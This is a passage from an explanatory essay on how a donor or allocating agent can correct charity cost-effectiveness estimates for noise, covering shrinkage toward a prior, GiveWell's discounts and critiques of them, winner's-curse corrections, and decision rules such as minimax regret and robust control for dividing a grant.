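Toby Ord, a philosopher then working with the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting toward a prior. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for the mugging case, even on a log scale. Real health programmes don't quite fit one either, because some do harm and a few save more money than they cost. If outstanding programmes are more common than a bell curve allows, the formula will discount some of them too much.

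More evidence reduces the discount. Karnofsky gives extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula gives the amount. If three independent analyses each put A at 24x with an error spread of 12x, the error variance of their average is 48 instead of 144. The weight rises to 0.25 and A's discounted value to 12x, level with B. Three analyses that all relied on the same trial would reduce the discount much less.

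### When errors multiply

The example treats errors as amounts added to the true value. Errors in cost-effectiveness models are mostly multiplicative, so an agent should normally apply the formula to the logarithms of the estimates and then convert the result back.

Treating the same spreads as proportions, on a log scale, can change the answer. A's estimate is then typically off by 50%, B's by 25% and C's by 17%, and the prior spread is 50%. A and B tie with medians of 13.9x, although A's mean is slightly higher, and C's median is 11.5x. A does better than on the ordinary scale because a programme truly worth 8x is less likely to get an estimate of 24x. That takes an error of 2.2 spreads on the log scale, compared with 1.3 on the ordinary scale. The rest of this section uses the ordinary scale because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

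### Haber's lower-bound rule

In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, which won a joint first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism, Noah Haber argued that GiveWell compares its best guesses with a threshold and ignores how uncertain they are, which biases it toward uncertain programmes and so toward worse ones. Haber proposed putting a range on the main inputs, running a simulation, and judging each programme by a lower bound, such as the 20th percentile of the results, which the programme has an 80% chance of exceeding.

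On a bell curve, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so A's 20th percentile is 24 − 0.84 × 12, or 13.9x.

| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate as published | 24x | 16x | 12x | A |
| 20th percentile of the estimate | 13.9x | 12.6x | 10.3x | A |
| Shrinkage | 9.6x | 12x | 11.2x | B |
| Shrinkage, then 20th percentile | 6.4x | 9.62x | 9.69x | C |

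The rule still selects A when applied to the raw estimates. It penalises noise but doesn't account for how unusual 24x would be for a programme of this kind. A stricter percentile would select B if it were below about the 16th, or C if it were below about the 2nd, but the rule includes no basis for preferring one percentile to another.

Haber also suggested ranking programmes by their chance of beating a threshold. On the raw estimates, A has a 91% chance of being above 8x, and B and C each have a 98% chance. This version does reject A but can't separate B from C, because it doesn't account for how far above the threshold each is likely to be.

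When the agent applies the lower-bound rule after shrinkage, it penalises noise twice and picks C. It gives up 0.8x in expected value for a narrower range, which is strange if the donor wants to do the most good on average.

A commenter on Haber's essay objected that ordinary errors may do little harm if a few programmes are vastly better than the rest. Haber replied that the proposed rules respond strongly to the lower tail of a distribution and barely to the upper one. This protects a funder from inflated estimates but also rules out programmes with a small but real chance of a very large benefit. The programme in the first section with a 90% chance of being worth 5x and a 10% chance of being worth 95x has a mean of 14x but a 20th percentile of 5x. A funder using a lower-bound rule with a bar of 8x would reject it.

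GiveWell first responded to Haber's essay in December 2022, saying that it made only ad hoc adjustments for uncertainty and that the essay had moved it toward considering something more systematic. A year later, it rejected the lower-bound rule as double discounting. GiveWell thinks that most of its inputs already reflect what its researchers believe after weighing the evidence sceptically, so a further penalty would push the results away from those beliefs. The rule would lower estimates most for programmes with uncertain evidence, such as deworming.

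### GiveWell's adjustments to its inputs

Instead of discounting the final multiple, GiveWell discounts the numbers that go into it. The largest of these input adjustments apply to trial results.

| Programme | Share of the trial effect GiveWell keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (adult income) | 13% | One unreplicated result, too large to fit the effects on schooling |
| Vitamin A supplements (child deaths) | 74% | Older trials, and a poorly understood mechanism |
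| Seasonal malaria medicine | Roughly all | Several well-run trials with consistent results |

Many of the vitamin A trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, before researchers routinely registered their plans in advance. Vitamin A should prevent deaths mainly by reducing measles and diarrhoea, but the measured effects on those illnesses are smaller than the fall in deaths would suggest. A randomised trial of treatment for acute malnutrition would be unethical, and the available studies probably exaggerate the benefit, so GiveWell discounts their estimates relatively steeply.

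GiveWell mostly sets these percentages by judgement, without writing down a prior, but the shrinkage formula can show what each percentage implies. If the prior mean is zero effect, keeping 13% of the deworming result implies an error spread about 2.6 times the prior spread, while keeping 74% of the vitamin A result implies an error spread about 0.6 times the prior spread. A critic can then ask whether the deworming evidence is that much worse.

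GiveWell adjusts other inputs as well. It uses an average across countries when a charity's own figures imply an implausibly low cost per vitamin A supplement. For water chlorination, it has used a "plausibility cap", a ceiling on the effect it will believe. A cap lowers every result above the ceiling to the same value and leaves results below it unchanged, however noisy they are. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who shared first prize with Haber, recommended a formal Bayesian calculation instead. GiveWell said it would consider this, and that it had already used a Bayesian approach for deworming.

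An evaluator could instead enter the raw data without any sceptical adjustments, then shrink the final multiple toward a prior for that programme. GiveWell accepts that this could work in principle and would prefer it to a fixed percentile, but has practical objections. Its researchers have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes than of what multiple a deworming programme should have. Mistakes would be harder to spot if the inputs no longer had to look sensible. Some inputs are also pure judgement, so there is no raw figure to enter.

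These are reasonable objections, but GiveWell can't show that its method is more accurate. The method also depends on researchers noticing every input that needs a discount, and they missed the noisy insecticide tests.

### Telling whether a figure has already been discounted

GiveWell's published multiples already include these adjustments, so an agent that treats them as raw data and shrinks them will discount twice. Suppose an evaluator had already shrunk its estimates to get the 12x for B and 11.2x for C. An agent that shrank them again would get 10x for B and 10.6x for C, and would wrongly choose C.

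The percentile range that GiveWell puts around a multiple, such as 7x to 27x in the Uganda model, describes what its researchers believe after making their adjustments. It corresponds to the "remaining spread" column in the first table, but an agent could mistake it for the error spread used in the formula. A wide remaining spread means that the programme may turn out much better or worse than its estimate, and isn't a reason to expect a worse result.

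An agent can look for several signs that someone has already discounted a figure.

- The model may use a smaller effect than the study it cites, as GiveWell's does for deworming. If the two numbers match, nobody has discounted that input.
- The spreadsheet may label the discount, usually as an "internal validity" or "replicability" adjustment. Other adjustments have different purposes. One GiveWell workbook lists sheets for funging and for effects that the main model excludes, and neither corrects for noise.
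- In a large set of estimates, the agent can compare well-studied programmes with poorly studied ones. With a prior spread of 4x, raw estimates with an error spread of 12x should vary by about 12.6x, and those with an error spread of 2x by about 4.5x. After shrinkage the order reverses, to about 1.3x and 3.6x. If the poorly studied programmes have the most extreme estimates, the figures are probably raw.
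- The agent can run the formula backwards. If A's 24x were the result of shrinkage toward 8x, the raw estimate would have been 168x, which is hard to believe. B's 16x would have started at 24x and C's 12x at 13x, which are both possible.

The last two tests assume that the evaluator's prior resembles the agent's. They also can't detect a figure that the evaluator has only partly discounted, which is probably the usual case. If an agent finds one raw input in a model that is otherwise adjusted, it should discount only that input.

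When none of this settles whether a figure has already been discounted, the agent should rank the programmes twice, once with the figures as given and once with them shrunk. Often the same programme will win both times. If the winner changes, the agent can ask the evaluator whether the figure was discounted, or tell the donor that the choice depends on this. By default, it makes sense to treat a charity's own figure or a study's headline result as raw, and a figure from an evaluator that publishes its adjustments as already discounted. GiveWell's lookbacks give only weak support for a further general cut to its multiples.

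### Choosing the prior

Choosing the prior is the hardest step. It can be the average of a class of similar programmes, but somebody has to decide which programmes count as similar. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities, from all charities or from everything people do to help others, and points out that nobody has the average for any of these.

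In the example, each of the three programmes can win if the agent chooses the right class. The spread stays at 4x here.

| Prior mean | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.2x | 9x | 10x | C |
| 8x | 9.6x | 12x | 11.2x | B |
| 16x | 16.8x | 16x | 12.8x | A |

The average multiple for everything an evaluator examined, including what it rejected, would make a better prior mean than 16x, the average for the grants GiveWell approved in 2025. GiveWell chose those grants because they had high estimates, and an agent's list will include many programmes that GiveWell would have turned down.

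The spread of the prior matters too. With the mean at 8x, B ranks first if the spread is between about 2.8x and 10.6x, C if it is smaller, and A if it is larger. Saying "I have no idea how good these programmes are" amounts to choosing a very wide prior, which barely changes the estimates. Karnofsky considers this a mistake, because anyone who has watched charitable projects succeed and fail knows something about what to expect.

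People who agree about an estimate can have very different priors. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. If 95% of such charities fall within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for about $260, compared with about $4,500 if they fall within a 10,000-fold range. Barry thought that disagreement about this range might explain why GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended different charities.

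A record of past revisions, such as GiveWell's lookbacks, can provide a rough estimate of the spread of errors. It is less useful for setting the prior, because few programmes have had their results measured well enough to show how true values vary across programmes.

The choice of prior then depends on judgement. Karnofsky thought that intuition draws on many reference classes at once, and that a formal prior, limited to what someone can name and justify, might be less accurate. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let other people challenge it. An allocating agent should at least write down its prior before it looks at the estimates, so that it can't pick a reference class that favours a programme it already prefers. It should then test how far the prior can move before the choice changes. B remains the choice for any prior mean from about 5.3x to 14x, which is fairly reassuring,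 whereas a range of only 7x to 9x would not be.

### The "wrong-way reduction" objection

Christian Smith, who used to be the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, thinks this approach promises too much. Smith's 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on the website Coverage Critic, takes the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. The term means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something nobody has. In Smith's view, Bayes' rule is such a procedure here because it needs a well-founded prior.

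Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the results. Most funders have no such data, so they invent the prior. Some treat every possibility as equally likely, but ignorance about a question doesn't make its answers equally probable. Suppose trials show that a vitamin supplement works and a charity wants to give three times the dose. Nobody knows whether the benefit grows faster or slower than the dose. Smith would rather ask someone who knows about vitamins than assign each possibility a 50% chance and carry on calculating.

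Smith also doubts that Karnofsky's intuitions are priors. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, even if it is poorly justified. If Karnofsky can rarely do the calculation, he is using ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

One reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. A commenter asked Christian Smith how to adjust for the optimizer's curse without using probability, either openly or implicitly. Smith didn't offer a formula, but said that people should acknowledge the problem and that any particular prior is often very hard to defend. The discount formula supports the commenter, because taking an estimate at face value means setting w to 1. That assumes either that the estimate has no error or that the prior is infinitely wide, which is much harder to defend than a rough guess of 8x.

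In a forum discussion of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, another commenter worried about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, because estimates for the research are much less reliable. Smith's objection is also strongest for such comparisons, because an agent most needs a prior when it compares very different causes but has the least basis for choosing one. For bed nets and vaccines, decades of trials and cost data narrow the possibilities, and a rough prior will usually do better than none. Smith advises examining a programme with several different models, funding things whose results soon become visible, and learning more before deciding.

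### Estimating the prior from the estimates

Empirical Bayes methods partly answer Smith by estimating the prior from the data. They work when someone has estimated many similar things in the same way. Estimates vary both because the true values differ and because of error, so subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates gives the variance of the true values. If the estimates for fifty programmes have a standard deviation of 6x and the errors have a standard deviation of 4.5x, the true values have a standard deviation of about √(6² − 4.5²), or 4x. The prior mean is the average of the fifty estimates.

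Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, illustrate the method with elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. The estimates of how much each school raised test scores had a spread of 0.121 standard deviations, with an average standard error of 0.052. The same subtraction gives a true spread of roughly 0.11, so most of the variation between schools was real and the estimates needed only modest shrinkage. They also show that the simple bell-curve formula often remains a good choice for selecting the best or worst performers even when true values don't follow a bell curve, although it underrates the few schools that really are exceptional.

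Three programmes are far too few for this method. The estimates of 24, 16 and 12 have a variance of about 37, while their average error variance is about 55. Because the estimates vary less than we would expect from their errors alone, we would conclude from this method that the programmes are all equally good. Andrews and colleagues think that even 13 sites in a job-training experiment would probably be too few to estimate a prior well.

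The usual method also assumes that noisy estimates and precise ones come from programmes that are equally good on average. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied a case where this is false, using estimates of how well poor children who grew up in each American neighbourhood did later in life. The better neighbourhoods tended to have fewer poor children, so their estimates were noisier. Standard shrinkage pulled those estimates toward an average that was too low for them. For a few outcomes, picking neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than picking them by the raw ones.

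Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, shrinks each estimate toward the average for places with similar precision. In simulations it captured over 90% of the possible gain in accuracy, while standard shrinkage captured 70% on average and as little as 40% for some outcomes.

New charities could create the same problem. An agent that shrinks estimates for new and established charities toward a common average will overrate the new ones if they are usually worse, and underrate them if they are usually better. In the example, A would rank above B if the true average for programmes as poorly studied as A were more than about 10.7x instead of 8x.

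Even an imperfect version of this is probably better than trusting one study at a time. *The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulated a funder that chooses programmes repeatedly and learns as it goes. The funder did substantially less good when it relied on a single study than when it combined evidence probabilistically and planned when to re-evaluate programmes.

### Rebuilding GiveWell's models

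Outsiders have tried some of these methods on GiveWell's figures. For GiveWell's contest, Tanae Rao, Sam Nolan and Hannah Rokebrand put a probability distribution on every input in GiveWell's models. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao then shrank the results toward a prior of 0.01 units of value per dollar (about 3x on GiveWell's scale) with a spread of 0.005. This moved New Incentives from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities.

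The ranking depended on how much of the uncertainty Rao included. With an eighth of each error spread, the order stayed the same, but New Incentives dropped to third with a quarter and to fourth with half. The same is true of the A, B and C example, where A would keep a discounted value of 18.2x and stay first if the agent recorded only a quarter of each error spread. An analyst who puts ranges on only a few inputs may therefore shrink the estimates too little and get the wrong order, even if the ranges understate every programme's uncertainty in the same proportion.

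Rao described the calculation as rough and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. The calculation also seems to discount twice, because the models it started from already contained GiveWell's sceptical adjustments and the prior then pulled the results down again. It shows that shrinkage can reorder GiveWell's top charities, but it isn't much of a reason to give less to New Incentives.

*Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model* describes another rebuild, an open-source tool that reproduces the models for all six top charities from GiveWell's November 2025 spreadsheets. Feedback from a GiveWell researcher helped the developer fix some mismatched inputs. Users can change any input and see how the ranking changes. An agent could use a tool like this to remove one sceptical adjustment at a time and see how much of a discount the published multiple already includes.

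### Correcting the winner's estimate without a prior

Economists have also developed corrections that need no prior. Andrews and colleagues estimate the winner's true value, taking its selection as given. Their basic method finds the true value at which the winning estimate would be the median of all estimates high enough to win. A won because its estimate of 24x was above B's 16x. If A were truly worth about 15.7x, half of its estimates above 16x would also be above 24x, so the corrected figure is about 15.7x.

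That is well above the 9.6x from shrinkage, because this method doesn't use the 8x average for programmes of this kind. It also changes only what the donor should expect from A, so it can't show that the agent should switch to B.

The paper's main example is JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts. Twelve of its 13 sites showed little effect on earnings, but the San Jose site showed a gain of more than $6,500 over two years. The government tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by an average of $1,135, a result too noisy to distinguish from zero. This looks like a case of the winner's curse. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high.

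For the actual data, though, the correction changed the San Jose estimate by $3 at most, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that luck was unlikely to have put it first. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme did work better there, perhaps because of its close ties with local employers, and that the new sites failed to reproduce whatever made the difference. They had to reconstruct the standard errors because the originals were lost, but their conclusion holds under fairly large changes to those errors. Discounting for noise would not have warned the government that the new sites might do worse, since to foresee that it needed to know why San Jose had succeeded.

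The correction matters more when the leading options are close. Andrews and colleagues also applied it to choosing the best neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas. The uncorrected estimates implied that children who moved there would rank 12.3 percentile points higher in the income distribution as adults. The paper's recommended version of the correction reduced this to 10.3 points and made the typical confidence interval about three times as wide.

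In simulations based on the same data, the ranges from empirical Bayes contained the true value as rarely as 1% of the time in some areas and over 80% of the time in others, partly because the true values didn't follow the bell curve the method assumed. Its point estimates can still be better than the raw ones, so an agent may do well to use them to choose where to give and use a separate method to state how sure it is.

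An evaluator could avoid the winner's curse more simply by choosing the winner with half the data and measuring it with the other half. In the JOBSTART simulations, this reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by about a quarter, because choices based on half the data were worse.

Later papers extend these corrections. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides corrected estimates for every position in a ranking. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the method recommended in *Inference on Winners* requires normally distributed errors with known variance, and that its interval still differs slightly from the ordinary one when one option is clearly best.

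None of these corrections is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* compared several of them in simulated experiments. The uncorrected estimate best predicted how well the winner would do when the options truly differed a lot, while repeated data-splitting predicted it best when they were similar. Uncorrected estimates were also best for choosing the winner whenever the options differed at all. But every option's outcomes were equally noisy in those experiments, whereas some charity estimates are much noisier than others. When one programme's error spread is six times another's, as with A and C, an agent needs to shrink the estimates before it chooses.

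## How to divide the money when the model may be wrong

Shrinkage works only when the agent has a credible estimate of the spread of errors, and model error may leave it without one. For example, GiveWell's stated ranges for the chlorine dispensers would have justified almost no discount, because they left out the uncertainty about the number of users.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, we know the probabilities but not the outcome, as with a net campaign that fails in one district out of ten. Under ambiguity, we have several models and don't know how much weight each deserves. Under misspecification, a model gives wrong probabilities in some unidentified way. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting under ambiguity and misspecification, which can lead to quite different grants.

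Suppose an agent has $10 million to divide between two new programmes, A and B. A supplies chlorine, and the charity that runs A reports how many people use the chlorine. If the reported number is right, A is worth 24x. If the true number is only a third of that, as was roughly the case with the dispensers, A is worth 8x. B is worth 16x either way.

| Allocation | Value if reported use is right | Value if use is a third of that | Worst regret |
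|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 24x | 8x | 8x |
| All to B | 16x | 16x | 8x |
| Half to each | 20x | 12x | 4x |

Regret is the difference between what an allocation achieved and what the best allocation would have achieved. If the agent gives everything to B and the reported use turns out to be right, it gets 16x when it could have had 24x, so its regret is 8x.

### Expected value averaged over models

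An agent that maximises expected value gives each case a probability and takes the average. If p is the chance that the reported use is right, A is worth

24p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 16p

which is more than 16x whenever p is above 50%. At 80%, A is worth 20.8x, and the agent gives it everything.

The agent only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point, which depends on how much the alternative is worth. If B were worth 12x, A would be the better choice at any p above 25%.

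### Maximin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for an agent that can't settle on one probability. The agent lists every probability it considers reasonable, works out each programme's expected value under the probability least favourable to that programme, and picks the programme with the highest result.

If the agent can't rule out any value of p, A's worst expected value is 8x and B's is 16x, so it picks B. If it is confident that p lies between 60% and 90%, A's worst expected value is 17.6x, so it picks A. If the range is 40% to 80%, A's worst is 14.4x, so it picks B. The agent never splits the money here, because moving a dollar from one programme to the other either always raises the worst expected value or always lowers it.

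Maximin can make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how good the current policy is but has only upper and lower bounds for a proposed one. There, the lower bound is always below the known value, so a maximin planner keeps the current policy whatever the data. Maximin is an extreme version of the lower-bound rule, and an allocating agent that used it with wide bounds would hardly ever fund a programme without a long record.

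### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. Under this rule, the agent chooses the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) applies the rule to planners who can divide a population between a familiar treatment and a new one. The same reasoning works for dividing money.

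Let a be the share of the money that goes to A. If the reported use is right, the money given to B would have done more good in A, and regret is 8(1 − a). If use is a third of that, the money given to A would have done more good in B, and regret is 8a. Raising a lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the worst regret is smallest when the two are equal, at a = ½. It is then 4x, half what it would be if all the money went to one programme.

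In general, if the familiar programme is worth W and the uncertain one is worth somewhere between L and U, then

share to the uncertain programme = (U − W) / (U − L)

and here (24 − 16)/(24 − 8) is ½. When both programmes are uncertain, Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a longer formula:

share to B = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

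If B could be worth anything from 13x to 16x, for example, B's share would fall to 8/19, or 42%.

The agent can repeat the calculation as evidence arrives. If a survey shows that at least half of the reported users are real, A is worth at least 12x and its share rises to 8/12, or two thirds. Manski illustrates this with a hypothetical summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. With it, they might complete anywhere from 0 to 4, so 32.5% of the pupils get it at first. As results come in each year, the bounds narrow and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

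Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the bounds. If someone persuaded the agent that A could be worth 40x, A's share would rise from 50% to 75%, even if 40x was very unlikely. A charity could therefore get more money by being optimistic about its best case.

The choice can also depend on options that the agent doesn't fund. Suppose the agent can't split the money and B is worth 15x. A's worst regret is 7x and B's is 9x, so the agent picks A. Now add programme C, which gets lapsed users to treat their water again. C is worth 30x if use is low and nothing if use is already high. A's worst regret becomes 22x, because in the low-use case the agent could have funded C. B's becomes 15x and C's is 24x, so the agent switches from A to B. An agent that keeps adding programmes to its list could switch between A and B many times without learning anything new about either.

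### A penalty for distance from a reference model

Hansen and Sargent's approach starts from a reference model, which the agent thinks is the best available but doesn't fully trust. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on these methods, describes an imaginary "evil alter ego" who changes the probabilities to make the agent's plan look as bad as possible. The opponent has to pay for moving away from the reference model, and the price is set by a number called θ (theta):

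penalised value = minimum over q of [ Σ qᵢuᵢ + θ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of case i in the reference model, qᵢ is the opponent's probability for it, and uᵢ is the plan's value in that case. The second sum, called relative entropy, measures how far q is from p. The minimum has a simple form:

penalised value = −θ log Σ pᵢ e^(−uᵢ/θ)

When θ is very high, the penalty on distortion is so large that the agent maximises expected value. As θ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the agent considers only the worst case.

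Suppose the reference model gives an 80% chance that the reported use is right.

| θ | Chance of low use after distortion, with all the money in A | Penalised value of all to A | Best share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20% | 20.8x | 100% |
| 10 | 55% | 18.2x | 87% |
| 5 | 86% | 15.3x | 43% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 11.2x | 17% |

B is worth 16x in both cases, so the opponent can't lower its value. At θ = 5, putting everything into A is worse than putting everything into B, yet the best plan still gives A 43%. With less money in A, the opponent gains less by distorting the probabilities and so distorts them less. At the best split, the distorted chance of low use is exactly 50%, which makes A and B equally good.

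The theory doesn't determine what θ should be for a charity grant. But a donor can use the second column to decide whether it makes sense to treat a 20% chance of failure as if it were 55%, which is easier than judging the number 10 directly.

Another version limits the relative entropy instead of penalizing it, so the agent prepares for the worst model within a fixed distance of its reference model. This is maximin expected utility with the set of models drawn around a best guess. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) sets out the connection formally. In the example, the agent gives everything to A if the limit is below about 0.22 and everything to B if it is above.

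Hansen and Sargent favor a middle course because considering only best guesses can mean ignoring bad possibilities that deserve some thought, while considering only bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. An agent that always picked B would have the second problem, because with an 80% chance that A's figures are right, it would usually give up a third of the good it could have done.

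### Cases that nobody listed

All four calculations include the case in which use is a third of what the charity reports, because someone had already thought of it. If the agent had listed only cases between 20x and 24x, every rule would have put all the money into A.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) addresses the problem of an incomplete list of possible cases. Standard decision theory treats each case as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each case a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, according to how far it belongs on the list. These numbers aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to one, so the agent can raise one without lowering the others.

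If the agent gives the low-use case a membership of 0.5 and the other case a membership of 1, and weights each regret accordingly, the two regrets become 8(1 − a) and 4a. They are equal when A gets two thirds of the money. The same weighting works badly with maximin. Multiplying the value of a case by a small weight makes the case look worse, so a doubtful case can decide the choice when it should matter less. Dominitz and Manski find that weighted expected value and weighted minimax regret always pass their three tests of reasonableness, while weighted maximin often fails.

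They also allow for a leftover case that nobody can describe. They put bounds on how good or bad each option could be in that case, rather than giving it a probability or leaving it out. For example, an agent might decide that if something unforeseen is wrong with both programmes, A could be worth anything from 0 to 24x and B anything from 10x to 20x. Under Manski's formula for two uncertain programmes, B then gets 20/34 of the money, or 59%. The bounds are still guesses, but the agent has stated them, so a critic can ask why B couldn't fall below 10x.

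### Whether a donor should be neutral to risk

One objection to any rule that splits the money for safety is that the tenth child a programme saves matters as much as the first, so a funder who cares about the total benefit should maximise expected value and accept the risk. A person may reasonably be more cautious with their own savings, because losing the last $10,000 hurts more than gaining another $10,000 helps. GiveWell says it aims to maximise expected value when it chooses its inputs.

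Dividing the money more safely means saving fewer lives on average. Suppose 16x means one life saved per $5,000, other multiples scale in proportion, and A's reported use has an 80% chance of being right.

| Use of the $10 million | Lives saved if use is right | Lives saved if use is low | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Half to each | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
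| All to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The equal split saves 300 fewer lives on average than giving everything to A, and giving everything to B saves 600 fewer. A funder who faced a hundred unrelated choices like this one would almost certainly save more lives by always choosing the riskier programme, A, because B would save more only if A's figures were wrong in more than half of them.

Manski has an example in which safety looks more attractive. A disease called x-pox will kill everyone in a community unless they get the right treatment. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving each treatment to half the people guarantees that half survive, while giving everyone the same treatment saves all of them or none. Manski thinks a health agency could reasonably do either. One reason to split is that losing a whole community may be worse than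 losing half of two communities. Donors to global health programmes rarely face that kind of risk, since even a failed $10 million grant doesn't undo what other programmes achieve.

Supporters of more cautious allocation have several replies, and they justify different things.

Even a risk-neutral funder should discount an estimate for error. An agent that values A at 20.8x instead of 24x has only corrected its expected value for the chance that the figures are wrong, and shrinkage does the same. But if the agent lowers the value further to 18.2x, as the penalty rule does when θ is 10, the cut could also reflect risk aversion. QuantEcon notes that someone who fully trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk would use exactly the same formula, which for normally distributed values subtracts the variance divided by 2θ. An observer who saw only the grants couldn't tell whether the agent distrusted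 its model or disliked risk. The argument that a discount only corrects for error therefore defends shrinkage but not the penalty rule.

Funding gaps are a separate reason to spread money. Suppose A's expected multiple starts at 20.8x and falls by 0.8x with each million dollars it receives. After $6 million it has fallen to 16x, and the other $4 million should go to B. A risk-neutral agent would make this split even if it were certain of every figure. But a small gift, such as $1,000, doesn't noticeably change either programme's multiple, so it should all go to A unless many other agents are about to do the same.

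The hardest reply to answer is that the agent may have no usable probability. Dominitz and Manski think decision theory must cover people who can't form credible probabilities. If nobody can say whether p is 20% or 80%, A's expected value is somewhere between 11.2x and 20.8x, and telling the agent to maximise expected value doesn't settle how to divide the money.

An agent that chooses A over B for a risk-neutral funder is implicitly betting that p is above 50%, though it may have little basis for that bet. It can usually find some evidence about p, such as who counted the users, whether the surveyors worked for the charity, and how similar counts held up when outsiders repeated them. If this evidence puts p clearly on one side of the break-even point, the agent should maximise expected value. If the evidence leaves p near the break-even point, an equal split loses little expected value,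 because A and B are worth almost the same. At p = 55%, for instance, A is worth 16.8x and the split 16.4x. Minimax regret is most useful when p could be well above or well below the break-even point and nobody can say which.

The funder with a hundred choices could ignore risk because the failures were unrelated. If all hundred charities counted users with the same flawed survey, they would fail together and the losses wouldn't average out. A risk-neutral funder still wouldn't accept a lower expected benefit to avoid that, but it should expect its results to vary much more than if the failures were unrelated.

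### The evidence from investing

For decades, investors have compared optimising with spreading money evenly, using far better data than charities have. In the standard method, mean-variance optimisation, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns move together. A computer then finds the mix with the best balance of return and risk.

*The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989) explains why many professional investors avoided the method. The optimiser tends to magnify errors in its inputs because it puts the most money into assets with overestimated returns. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and Michaud warned that without constraints the result can be worse than dividing the money equally. He still thought optimisation was better than many ad hoc methods at using information and fitting a portfolio to a client's needs.

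*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising models, many of them designed to cope with estimation error, with dividing the money equally among the assets. It used seven datasets and judged each model on returns from periods it had not been fitted to. None of the 14 consistently beat equal division on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. The gains from optimising were smaller than the losses from estimation error.

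DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic method would need to do better than equal division. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they got about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50. The 6,000-month figure is the source of a popular claim that investors should wait 500 years before using the method. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the academic sources behind this claim tell a less tidy story. The figure also depends on the number of assets and on the market, so it doesn't apply to simple rules in general.

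According to Michaud (2019), in *Comment on: Kritzman, M. 2006, "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?"*, Kritzman argued in 2006 that the criticism of optimisers for "error maximization" was hype. Michaud objects that Kritzman's case rests on two examples, but Michaud runs an investment firm and is defending his own best-known paper.

As with investments, an agent that optimises over charity estimates will put the most money where errors inflate the estimates most. There is also much less data on charities. An investor gets a new return for every asset each month, while GiveWell has published only a handful of lookbacks.

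The success of equal division doesn't carry over nearly as well to charity. DeMiguel and colleagues scored portfolios partly on how steady their returns were, which a risk-neutral donor doesn't care about. Investors also bid up the price of any asset that looks cheap, so assets don't stay enormously better than one another for long. Nothing similar happens to charities, so an excellent programme can stay many times better than an average one for years.

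In the earlier example of ten programmes averaging 10x, an agent that funded the programme with the highest estimate got 13.3x on average despite the optimizer's curse, while equal division would have got 10x. Equal division does about as well only when errors are so large that the ranking contains almost no information, as might happen if a few estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

An agent shouldn't divide money equally among every charity it can find. Equal division makes more sense within a short list that an evaluator has already screened, such as GiveWell's top charities. If the agent can't tell which of them is best, dividing the money equally doesn't lower the expected value. An agent could also cap the share that any one programme receives. In the example with A at 20.8x and B at 16x, a cap of 80% lowers the expected value by about 1x and protects the other 20% of the money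 from a mistake in A's model.

### Cluster thinking

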